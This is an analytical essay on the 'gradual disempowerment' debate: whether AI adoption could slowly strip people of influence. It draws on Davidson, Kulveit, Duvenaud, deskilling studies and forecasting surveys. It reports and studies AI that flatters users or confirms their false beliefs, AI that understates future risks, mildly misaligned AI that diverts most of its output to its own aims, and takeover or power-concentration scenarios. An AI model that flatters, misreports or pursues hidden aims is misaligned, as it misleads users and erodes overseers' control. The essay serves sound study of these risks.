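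The polls don't refute this, since people mostly complain about jobs and electricity bills, the kinds of loss *Memetic Capture* predicts they will notice. But the argument is hard to test. Objections to AI-made culture would show that people have noticed the change, but a proponent can take a lack of objections as a symptom of it. A fairer test would compare heavy AI users with similar people who avoid it, as long as enough of those people remain.

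### Does resistance have to come early?

People usually object to a change after they feel it, and by then they may have less power to stop it. Suppose that opposition grows in proportion to *a*, the share of work people have handed to AI, and that their leverage shrinks in proportion to the share they still do, 1 − *a*. The pressure they can exert is then

*a*(1 − *a*).

Pressure peaks at 0.25, when AI does half the work. It is 0.09 both when AI does 10% of the work and when it does 90%, even though people have nine times as much to object to at 90%. If people instead anticipate the loss and already object as strongly as they ever will, pressure is 1 − *a*, where *a* is AI's share of the work, so it is greatest at the start. On these assumptions, the social singularity would help people most if it came soon.

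People's leverage doesn't depend only on their work. Residents who never had a job could still refuse planning permission for a data centre, and AI will need land and electricity even if it needs little human labour. This supports the skeptics, but it also favours acting early, because a zoning ban stops new buildings and leaves existing ones running, including more than 200 in Ohio. A state or national government that wants more data centres can also overrule the town.

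What people demand matters as much as when they demand it. If workers strike for higher pay, their employer has a stronger reason to automate, which may leave them with less bargaining power next time. The dockworkers' ban on full automation helps them keep their bargaining power, because ports will still need them when the contract expires in 2030. But until then, their employers can study automated ports abroad and plan how to replace them.

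## Does a slow process give time to correct it?

People who resist early have to object to losses that most others haven't felt yet. Some skeptics doubt that anyone needs to resist early. They deny premise 5, that correction comes too late, arguing that a process that takes years gives people years to notice and stop it.

### The case for waiting

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow process would leave time to correct it. A coup or an AI takeover may become obvious only when it is too late to respond, and whoever is behind it will fight back. Gradual disempowerment would happen in plain view, and typically nobody would be sabotaging the response. Once it had begun, people would understand it far better and have more capable AI to help them. In the extreme version, in which everyone loses power, everyone would also have a very strong reason to stop it. Davidson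 concludes that most of the work on this risk can wait.

Davidson adds that the delay would give engineers time to fix AI that serves people's interests imperfectly. Millions of AI systems could spend those years on alignment research, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people. If they started out aligned well enough to make some progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He therefore doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, though he allows that it might if what people want proves very hard to specify.

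His argument is a good reason to study the faster dangers first, but a weaker reason to postpone safeguards, because some safeguards are easy to put in place only at the start. For example, a hospital can keep training radiologists much more easily than it can find people to teach them after a generation in which none were trained.

A shared interest in stopping the process also doesn't settle who should act first. Davidson expects cooperation to be fairly easy, since only a few governments and AI companies lead the field and they deal with each other repeatedly. A commenter answered that parties who would all gain from a deal can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

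### Would AI advisers sound the alarm?

Another critic of the original paper argued in an online debate that people wouldn't have to discover the danger for themselves. Before a board or a government changed how it was run, its members could ask an AI what would happen. If it predicted that they would lose all their power, they would choose something else. This requires only that leaders want to stay in power, even if only for selfish reasons, and that the AI answers honestly.

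A defender of the paper imagined an honest AI adviser that confirms the danger and says the only remedy is a massive reform of the government, but declines to help because destabilising the government is illegal and government-aligned AI systems are overseeing it. Another defender argued that any organisation would fall behind if it spent days discussing a question that its rivals' AI systems settle in seconds. The critic replied that leaders could let AI make nearly every decision and still ask where those decisions were taking them. That seems right, since asking takes very little effort, but acting on the answer could put an organisation at a serious disadvantage if it meant giving up a system that competitors keep.

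One commenter asked Davidson why political leaders so often listen to bad advisers today. Davidson had already tried to build the best case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, companies know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers like flattery and honest answers make the companies look bad. Their AI is accurate about things customers can check but understates future risks. A few people use more honest models, but everyone else treats their warnings as attacks.

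Davidson still thinks this is unlikely, because AI that has to be truthful about checkable matters may well be truthful in general, and because the companies' own employees would want honest advice. He is less sure that AI advisers would give enough warning of a future that was merely much worse than it could have been.

Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude, including how people rate an AI that tells them what they want to hear. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Its ratings were within one severity level of human ratings over 95% of the time. In the most worrying cases about beliefs, Claude usually agreed with suspicions or grand ideas that users already had, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and rarely invented anything. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential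 for at least moderate harm, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Users tended to approve of potentially harmful conversations, but when there were signs that the harm had actually happened, their ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who had acted against their own values gave much lower ratings than average. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted a false belief still gave higher ratings than average. A false belief feels true to the person who holds it, so an adviser that gave its users a falsely reassuring picture of the future might keep them satisfied.

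This evidence is limited because people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker reply. In a separate test with 360 artificial prompts, the researchers used a standard preference model, which scores replies during training, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. The replies it picked were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest. Ordinary training may therefore neither remove the problem nor make it much worse.

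Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so at least one company has let its staff publish findings that make its product look bad. This favours Davidson, whose pessimistic scenario requires companies to stop allowing such publications.

### Can people take the work back?

A warning helps only if people can still change course. Proponents worry that it is much easier to delegate work to AI than to take it back. People lose skills they don't use, employers close the departments that used to do the work, and other organisations come to depend on the new system.

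The best-known evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot these growths in late 2021. The centres then used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The proportion in which doctors found at least one adenoma, the type of growth they most want to catch, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average. The researchers suspect that regular help from AI had made the doctors less attentive without it.

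But the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and carried out nearly twice as many examinations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also lacks data on how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find.

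Another reason for doubt is that doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI switched on, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. The difference could be chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

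| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. They suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. That would be encouraging, but the trial is a weak test for the experienced doctors because the AI hadn't improved their results, so they may never have relied on it. The beginners benefited from it, but they were also gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

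*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The colonoscopy evidence is still too weak to show that experienced professionals permanently lose their skills.

A profession can lose a skill when its members retire without being replaced, even if no individual member forgets it. Suppose a tax authority has 1,000 inspectors, hands their work to AI and stops hiring, and 5% of the remaining inspectors retire each year. After ten years it has about 600, and after thirty about 215. If each inspector can train one beginner at a time and training takes three years, 600 inspectors could restore the original number in one round of training. With 215, it would take three rounds, or nine years, even if nobody else retired. After the last inspector leaves, nobody at the authority can teach the job.

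The work may also grow until people can no longer do it without AI. Anthropic's engineers now produce far more code with AI than they used to write by hand. To return to writing by hand, the company would have to hire many more engineers or accept much less code. A government that let AI administer a much more complicated tax system would face a similar choice. It could simplify the system before returning the work to people, but anyone who had arranged their affairs around the complicated rules would have a reason to object.

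### A loss that never looks large

Davidson expects people to understand the problem better as it unfolds, but they may judge each year only against the recent past. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this a shifting baseline in 1995. Each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so nobody saw the full decline.

Suppose that people's influence falls by 3% a year, and that they react once they notice a loss of 10%.

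| Year | Influence left | Loss since the start | Loss over the past two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 11.5% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 54.4% | 45.6% | 5.9% |

People who compare the present with the starting point react in year four, but those who compare it with two years earlier never react, even after losing nearly half their influence. The second group would miss any steady decline slower than about 5.1% a year.

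In this example a memory of just four years would be enough, and governments have decades of figures on wages, employment and the labour share, so anyone can compare current figures with those from a fixed date. But no such series exists for influence itself. Researchers would have to measure things like how often officials overrule an AI recommendation, or how often a law follows public opinion when companies oppose it. They would need to start soon, because nobody can collect the figures for 2026 later.

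Sharma and colleagues suggest that individuals might similarly get used to AI so gradually that they don't notice its downsides until they depend on it.

### Do urgent problems crowd out slow ones?

Even a government that measured the decline accurately might still deal with other problems first. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that AI systems built to attract attention will fill the news with sudden, emotional events. Sahoo expects governments to respond by moving money and experts from long-term planning to emergencies. The argument is that experts who could have spotted slow dangers will then leave, and officials who can no longer make decisions well will hand more of them to AI, which will weaken their abilities further.

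Sahoo expresses this loss of human capacity in an equation:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − α).

Here C is the ability of people in an institution to challenge AI recommendations, and D is the share of decisions they delegate. The annual loss of this ability is δ from delegation and α from lack of practice. The main scenario sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. With full delegation and no practice, the ability falls by 17% a year, leaving about 6% after 15 years. Sahoo estimates that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years if the ability is assumed to decline more slowly and 8 to 12 if it declines faster.

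These dates deserve little weight. The equation doesn't allow capacity to grow, so Sahoo has assumed the irreversibility that the model is supposed to demonstrate. The historical evidence is also unreliable. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes this as a drop from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007.

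The underlying idea is still plausible. The American government took only days to force two Anthropic models off the market over a security scare, but a ministry that stops training people is unlikely to cause a comparable scare. Sahoo proposes budgets for long-term work that governments can't divert during a crisis, and a rule that people must deliberate on certain important decisions, even if AI would be faster. Both would probably help even if the model is wrong. Crises can also draw attention to a slow problem, if one of its effects is dramatic enough.

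### Slow harms that people corrected

Ozone loss, leaded petrol and smoking all did their damage over decades, and in each case a profitable industry had reasons to resist change. People still acted, though at very different speeds.

| Harm | Early warning | Major correction | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the ozone layer | 1974 | 1996: rich countries end production of the main chemicals, with few exceptions | 22 |
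| Smoking | 1950 | About 2005: the share of American adults who smoke is half its 1965 level | 55 |
| Lead in petrol | 1925 | 1996: the United States bans it for road vehicles | 71 |

The ozone layer is the best example in Davidson's favor. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy this layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. In 1985 British scientists reported a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica. They could detect it because their station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, which gave them a fixed baseline. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. A few companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes, so consumers gave up very little. Even so, scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover fully until about 2066.

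Smoking is more like the Claude conversations, because users enjoyed the product that was harming them. Researchers established the danger in 1950 by comparing smokers with non-smokers, but a similar comparison will become harder for AI if nearly everyone uses it. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and under 12% did by 2022. Public-health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the industry defended it for decades. American regulators began to phase it out in the 1970s, partly to protect health and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to reduce other pollution. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

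These cases show that people can correct a slow harm after years of denial and lobbying. But none of the three harms took away people's power to correct it. CFCs didn't weaken the governments that banned them, and smokers could still vote. With gradual disempowerment, the harm would be the loss of influence itself, so each year of delay would leave people less able to respond.

### How slow is slow enough?

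Suppose people can force a correction until they have lost half their influence. They would have about 69 years if they lost 1% a year, 23 years at 3%, and less than seven at 10%. A response as fast as the one to ozone loss would be just in time at 3% but far too slow at 10%. A response as slow as the one to smoking would be in time only at 1%. The halfway point is arbitrary, but the example shows that the skeptics' argument requires slow adoption, and calling the process "gradual" doesn't establish that. Mowshowitz doesn't expect slow adoption and thinks the whole process could take a fairly small number of years.

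Time also helps only if people use it to preserve their ability to do the work without AI. The Polish colonoscopy trial suggests a practical way to do this, although it had a different purpose. The AI was off on some days, so doctors kept doing the examination without it and researchers could measure how well they did. A court, tax authority or ministry could also turn its AI off on randomly chosen days, publish how its staff's performance compares with a fixed starting year, and hire and train enough people to take over if necessary. This would cost money every year, with no visible benefit unless the institution needed to take the work back. In industries where competitors skip that expense, a government would probably have to require it of everyone.

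## Would all people lose power, or only most of them?

A ministry that can't manage without its AI has lost the ability to do the work, but somebody may still be able to tell the AI what to do. That person would keep her power even if everyone else lost theirs. This is the basis of Davidson's main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that the most convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He finds it much harder to believe that everyone would lose power, so he disputes premise 6, that the loss reaches nearly everyone and lasts.

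Davidson guesses that, if alignment is solved, this outcome is ten times less likely than either of those dangers. He gives no absolute figures and describes his notes as very rough, based on a couple of days' reading. If each of the other two dangers had a 20% chance, this one would have a 2% chance. One of the original paper's authors objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst ones, and Davidson qualified his summary in response. A 2% chance of humanity permanently losing its say would justify a lot of work, though less than the other two dangers would.

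Duvenaud is far more pessimistic, but he doesn't expect a purely gradual process either. In August 2025 he told Wiblin that he saw a 70–80% chance of almost everything he values being destroyed by 2100. He thinks the most likely future starts with some gradual disempowerment and ends in an alignment failure or a faster takeover. He sees only a 5–10% chance of a stable world power that locks in the wrong values, because he expects competition to prevail. Davidson worries more about the few people who might end up holding power.

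### What counts as misaligned?

The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means and partly about what modestly aligned AI would do to the world. Kulveit says his scenario doesn't need misaligned AI if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that the scenario needs misalignment if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity would want after full reflection. Davidson replied that even if AI met only the first, more modest standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

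An AI devoted to human welfare is a difficult case for both of them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with a correctly specified welfare goal would tend to weaken people's ability to overrule it, because the goal gives that loss so little weight. Suppose that people's power to overrule an AI adds 0.1 units of welfare a year by catching rare mistakes, while consulting them loses 1 unit through delays. The AI would stop consulting them, which would leave people 0.9 units better off but no longer in charge. Davidson could call this AI misaligned, since people also want a say, but then engineers have to specify that wish too, and "solving alignment" becomes much harder.

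### Whose orders would a government's AI follow?

Davidson asks how, concretely, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose their power. They have formal authority and wealth, and if alignment is solved, they will also have honest AI advice about where things are heading. Competition would have to overcome these advantages and their strong desire to stay powerful.

Kulveit thinks this misdescribes how states and large companies work, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. A chief executive who gave up on growth, for instance, would probably lose her job to someone who hadn't. He therefore expects an institution's AI to serve the institution's interests, which would leave its head, like the British king, with a title but little power.

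One author sketched how this could happen without anyone choosing it. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI internally. Some officials want its basic instructions to put world peace first, others want national interests first, and the instructions end up a muddle of both. Factions then compete to edit them. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone outside it is permanently marginalized.

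The sketch is plausible, but its ending supports Davidson's argument, because a power structure normally includes people who gain from its growth. Kulveit's argument requires one that grows without benefiting even its own leaders. Davidson also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. This objection is less persuasive, because a state's formal goals are a poor guide to what it will do. The Soviet constitution of 1936, for example, promised freedom of speech.

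Kulveit makes a better argument when he says that the American state and its citizens would fight any attempt to align government AI to the president personally. The safeguards that stop one leader from capturing the AI also stop her from redirecting it when it goes wrong. A legislature could still redirect it, but only if enough members agreed on what was wrong.

### Does keeping control cost too much?

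The authors also reply that leaders who insist on staying in charge will lose to leaders who don't. A proponent modeled this with two teams, each made up of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B tells its AI to do the same, but only in ways that guarantee its people stay in charge. The more powerful team survives. The proponent expects that to be team A, whose people no longer run it.

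The critic who expects leaders to consult AI advisers saw no reason why only one team should survive, or why B's constraint should put it at much of a disadvantage. He argued that if alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does and still let B's people decide, in the long run, how to use the resources. B would then have almost an even chance of winning.

If alignment isn't solved, B has to stop and work on it. The critic supposed that B's lead over A could be anything from −3 to +3 months, all equally likely, that the work takes a month, and that it succeeds half the time. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, so its chance is

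(2/6) × (1/2) = 1/6,

a third of what it was. The critic called this a failure of alignment, because B loses through the cost of making its AI safe and A never tried to keep control.

Much depends on whether the team that keeps people in charge loses power once or repeatedly. Suppose two equal teams would otherwise grow at the same rate. A single 10% loss leaves B with about 47% of their combined power (0.9 ÷ 1.9). If staying in charge instead reduces B's power relative to the other team by 10% every year, B has about 11% of the combined power after 20 years and 0.5% after 50. The critic expects a single loss. One of the authors expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, so that companies use unsafe AI even when they know how to build safe AI. Their disagreement depends on how large the loss would be and how long it would continue, but neither offers evidence on these points.

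### Could the leaders make a deal?

If the cost does recur, rivals could agree that all of them will pay it. Davidson is right that repeated dealings would help, as a standard example from game theory shows. Each year two powers decide whether to hold back or race. Holding back together is worth 3 to each, and racing together is worth 1. A power that races alone gets 5. Let δ be the weight a leader puts on next year compared with this one. If any breach leads both sides to race forever after, holding back pays when

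3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which works out as δ ≥ 0.5. A leader who cares about next year at least half as much as this one will keep the deal.

That result depends on the victim of a breach being able to retaliate. If racing alone for one year put a power permanently ahead, it would get 5 every year and would gain by breaking the deal, however patient its leader was. In a truly gradual process no single year should be decisive, so the slow pace supports Davidson's argument here.

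Dividing the gains is harder, because two powers might both prefer any limit on military AI to none, yet one wants equal forces and the other wants to keep its lead. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't settle which limit to choose, and each can hold out for better terms. Duvenaud, in his interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares the problem to a world war that everyone sees coming and brings closer by trying to prevent it. He also says that people have a lot of influence now but coordinate badly, and that by the time AI makes coordination easy, they may have little influence left.

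Fewer rivals are also easier to reconcile. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to 2025 figures in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Three companies form only 3 pairs of rivals, whereas twenty would form 190. But market share doesn't show how many other companies or countries could build a competing model, and some of them would have more to gain from a race than the current leaders would.

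### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson tried to write a convincing story in which everyone loses power. The story has about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of firms adapting AI for particular customers, and several rival blocs, including the United States, China, the European Union and the Middle East. He didn't let power pass to a small elite first, because he thinks such an elite would be very hard to dislodge.

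The AI in this story is mildly misaligned. It spends part of its effort on aims that no human values, though it doesn't try to take over. Businesses use it anyway because it helps them compete. Eventually, more than 99% of the value an owner's AI produces goes to the AI's own aims, and she gets the rest. She might rationally accept this. If the AI produces 1,000 times as much as she could without it and she keeps 1%, she still has ten times as much.

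People then adopt beliefs that make sense of what they are already doing. Some decide that AI deserves to inherit the future, and others say they don't care what happens in 20 years. Those who object use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

The elites fail to stop it because there are hundreds of them and they personally stay alive and rich. Some refuse to deal with rivals whose beliefs or past actions they find unforgivable. One country's AI also can't confirm that another's will keep a promise without inspecting the other AI's training data and code. The other country refuses the inspection because it fears the inspector would pass on its secrets.

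Davidson concluded that the story is coherent but such a large cultural change is unlikely. He expects power to be more concentrated than the story assumes, which would make a deal easier. He also points out that culture often changes because older generations die, and he expects people in this future to live much longer. A commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, once they stop working and lose touch, and that the proponents expect the same to happen to nearly everyone. This is a good answer to his point about lifespans, but not to his point about concentration.

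The story relies on misaligned AI, so it doesn't refute Davidson's classification, but it shows how broad the term "misalignment" can be. Engineers trying to prevent a takeover look for AI that deceives them or escapes their control, and they could miss AI that openly wastes most of what it produces while its owners defend it. More alignment research wouldn't help much if customers preferred the misaligned product. Davidson's other scenario, in which companies sell flattering AI instead of truthful AI, assumes that alignment has been solved, but he thinks that scenario is unlikely too.

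### Nobody, a few or many?

The process could end with nobody in control, a few people in control, or many people in control through AI that represents them.

| End state | How it comes about | Early signs | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in control | Competition rewards whoever hands over most, and leaders keep only their titles | Leaders try to change what their institutions' AI does and fail, or stop trying | Limits agreed between rivals; people who can still do the work |
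| A few in control | States and companies no longer need most people, and AI obeys those at the top | Leaders' orders work, but courts, legislatures and voters can't block them | Checks and balances; strong AI for every branch of government |
| Many in control | People's own AI systems bargain, vote advice and litigate on their behalf | Ordinary people using AI win disputes with companies and agencies | A right to AI that is loyal to its user; widely shared ownership |

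Sahoo describes the first outcome as one in which people keep their votes and formal authority, but real power has moved to "optimization processes indifferent to human participation". To most people, this would look much like rule by a few, because they would have lost their leverage in both cases. An observer couldn't distinguish the two by looking at wages, employment or unequal ownership of capital. A better test is whether a leader who tries to change course can do so.

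Duvenaud expects a slow loss of influence to make a sudden seizure of power easier. The leader of a coup today has to persuade many soldiers, but once robots do the fighting, controlling the administrator's account may be enough.

Davidson's hopes depend on the third outcome. He thinks many problems of oversight would go away if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. Duvenaud doubts that governments would allow it. They have good reasons to stop AI from helping anyone build a bomb, but they may also not want it to help organise an effective protest. Officials could then have AI that does whatever they ask, while the public gets a restricted version. People could already check whether an ordinary user's AI will help them lawfully oppose the government that regulates it.

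### What if Davidson is right?

If a few dozen people kept their power and eight billion lost theirs, the danger would have a different name, but premise 6 would still be true as worded because nearly everyone would lose power. Even the critic who considers this outcome far more plausible than total disempowerment said it shouldn't reassure a typical person.

Duvenaud thinks it matters less whether people or machines rule than whether the state needs its citizens. He would fear a human dictator who could do without them, but a machine government that depended on them wouldn't scare him much.

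Rule by a few leaves more room for everyone else to have a decent life. The critic estimated that feeding everyone would cost around 1% of today's world output. A proponent replied that letting people live as comfortably as they do now takes nearly all of it. In an economy 100 times larger, though, that too would cost only about 1%. Even a mildly generous ruler could afford it, but her subjects would depend on that generosity lasting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* fairly cautions that concentrated power doesn't by itself prove permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts it must also explain how the power would do harm and why the usual means of correction would fail.

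The remedies can work against each other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an aligned AI able to dominate humanity would pursue bad outcomes if the people it obeyed had thoughtless or malicious goals. Progress on alignment makes AI less likely to escape control but gives more power to whoever controls it. International agreements have a similar drawback. Duvenaud suspects that only strong global coordination can produce a stable good outcome, which frightens him because a mistake could become permanent. A treaty that let only two governments run the most powerful AI would make the race easier to stop but would leave everyone else dependent on them.

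Some measures would help whichever side is right. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that several branches of government should have access to the best AI systems, and that people need better AI tools for making sense of the world. A court or legislature with its own AI could resist a president gathering power, or give a second opinion to a minister who no longer understood her own department. That second opinion would need to come from a different supplier's system, since *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that failures in the few dominant services could hit many organisations at once.

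## What do the two sides say would change their minds, and what do forecasters expect?

Some people who disagree about AI have worked together to find out what evidence would prove one of them wrong. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Kapoor and an *AI 2027* co-author looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. The two teams then set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

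Both teams agreed that AI might match human experts on all the standard benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029. They also agreed that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Both teams expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, but that forecast has already failed, at least in mathematics, where AI has since solved important open problems.

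In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. A slower route to the same technology wouldn't refute it. This is an incomplete test for gradual disempowerment, because AI could become competitive at most roles in 2045 without the view having failed by that standard.

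Both teams also think today's AI shouldn't control critical systems, including government decision-making. The *AI 2027* team might hand important decisions to AI later, after rigorous proof that it was aligned or adequately controlled.

### Which indicators have they proposed?

The joint statement ends with a promise to develop metrics that would distinguish the two futures early. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into a system that would warn when agents became capable enough to transform a particular field. They regard such capability as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient.

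They have since helped to start CRUX, a group of 17 researchers that tests AI on real tasks outside the laboratory. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes the group's first experiment, in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, and a person had to fix one of them. The experiment is a better guide to useful ability than an exam, but it can't show whether software companies will need fewer developers.

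*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the *AI 2027* team, uses a milestone that comes closer to measuring leverage. It defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The team's expected dates are now slightly earlier. Researchers could similarly ask a hospital or a ministry whether it would be worse off without its AI or without its staff.

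### Why is a middle position hard to hold?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that combining their view with that of *AI 2027* risks contradiction. Each view is a connected account of how technology changes society, so they expect that if theirs is wrong, it will be wrong as a whole. The two sides also can't agree on what they disagree about. Alexander treats self-improving AI as a central issue, while Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discuss it because they think the main obstacles lie outside the technology.

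Some of the disagreement is about priorities rather than predictions. The AI Futures Project disputes six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor. Two of them are about whether to give speculative risks a low priority and whether to prepare for risks that aren't immediate. People could agree on every probability and still disagree on those two questions.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor's economic and safety arguments are separate, so someone could take a middle position, expecting AI to spread slowly but doubting that people will keep control of it. This is roughly the view that disempowerment will be delayed.

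An earlier project tried to narrow the disagreement between 11 people worried about extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were forecasters with proven records. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the two groups hardly converged after eight weeks of reading, debating and looking for events, mostly before 2030, that would change their forecasts. The typical skeptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31.

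### How much of the dispute is about the word "aligned"?

Davidson says the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people in power. One of the original paper's authors called misalignment an "extremely weak condition", since today's systems aren't aligned either. Davidson's point weakens the argument only a little if "misaligned" covers every imperfect system, but much more if it covers only systems that seriously work against the people they serve.

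The two sides sometimes use different names for the same events. Davidson came to accept that competition could push people to hand control to AI that doesn't represent them, but he prefers to describe this as pressure to rely on misaligned AI. Similarly, if companies know how to make safe AI but don't use it, engineers have solved alignment in one sense, but the AI in use is misaligned.

| Claim in dispute | Question about words | Question of fact |
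|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment requires misaligned AI | Is AI "aligned" if it serves its developer and nobody else? | Could everyone else still change what it does? |
| Solving alignment would prevent disempowerment | Does "solving" mean finding a method or using it? | How much performance would companies lose by using it? |
| All humans would lose power | Does rule by a few dozen people count? | Could those few redirect their institutions' AI? |

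In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks for concrete cases in which competition would reward something harmful to people, such as no longer growing food, and for some analysis of how strong the incentive would be.

Another skeptic, replying to Kulveit and colleagues, argued that three features of the world make total disempowerment unlikely, including a basic level of alignment and human owners of capital who know what is happening and can redirect their AI. The skeptic conceded that if any of the three disappeared, feedback would make it hard to recover. Anyone who waited to see one disappear might therefore change their mind too late to help. A commenter doubted that awareness would be enough, since AI companies keep going despite risks they acknowledge and say that someone else would build the technology anyway.

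It is less clear what would reassure the proponents. One commenter passed on a description of their argument as "indefinite pessimism", because it doesn't specify what form the harm will take. A defender of the paper accepted that it isn't clear what could make proponents happy about the long-term future, even in principle, and thought this was part of taking the long term seriously. But a hypothesis can't be tested if no observation could weaken it, so proponents need to say which losses they expect and by when.

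### What would make a loss permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the failure-mode analysis from October 2026, counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it. It adds that delegation, lost influence and permanence each need separate evidence.

The analysis uses H for how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 to 1, and Q for the chance that they avoid losing it permanently. A country under temporary emergency rule might have a low H and a high Q. A rich democracy that has dismantled every alternative to its AI might still have a fairly high H but a low Q. A low Q would only be a forecast, and failure to recover by some date wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible. Anyone measuring H would have to decide whose influence counts and over which decisions.

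The same analysis shows why forecasts of disasters can't stand in for forecasts of gradual disempowerment. The total chance of a permanent existential outcome is

p(C) × (1 − R) + p(G).

Here p(C) is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, R is the chance that humanity avoids permanent harm if one happens, and p(G) is the chance of a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe. If p(C) is 10% and R is 90%, the chance of permanent harm from a catastrophe is 1%. Those figures don't limit p(G), which includes gradual disempowerment.

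### What do forecasters say about losing control?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its survey from May and June 2026, which asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These estimates don't cover a future in which everyone survives but has no influence.

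Another question in the survey is more closely related to influence over the state. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a severe loss for their citizens, but the forecast is about power concentration, and some of those countries might later recover.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports the results of the best-known survey of AI researchers, which 2,778 people answered in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Because the question combined the two outcomes, the results don't show how much of the 10% was for disempowerment. The question also didn't cover a gradual loss of influence to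 AI that remains under its owners' control.

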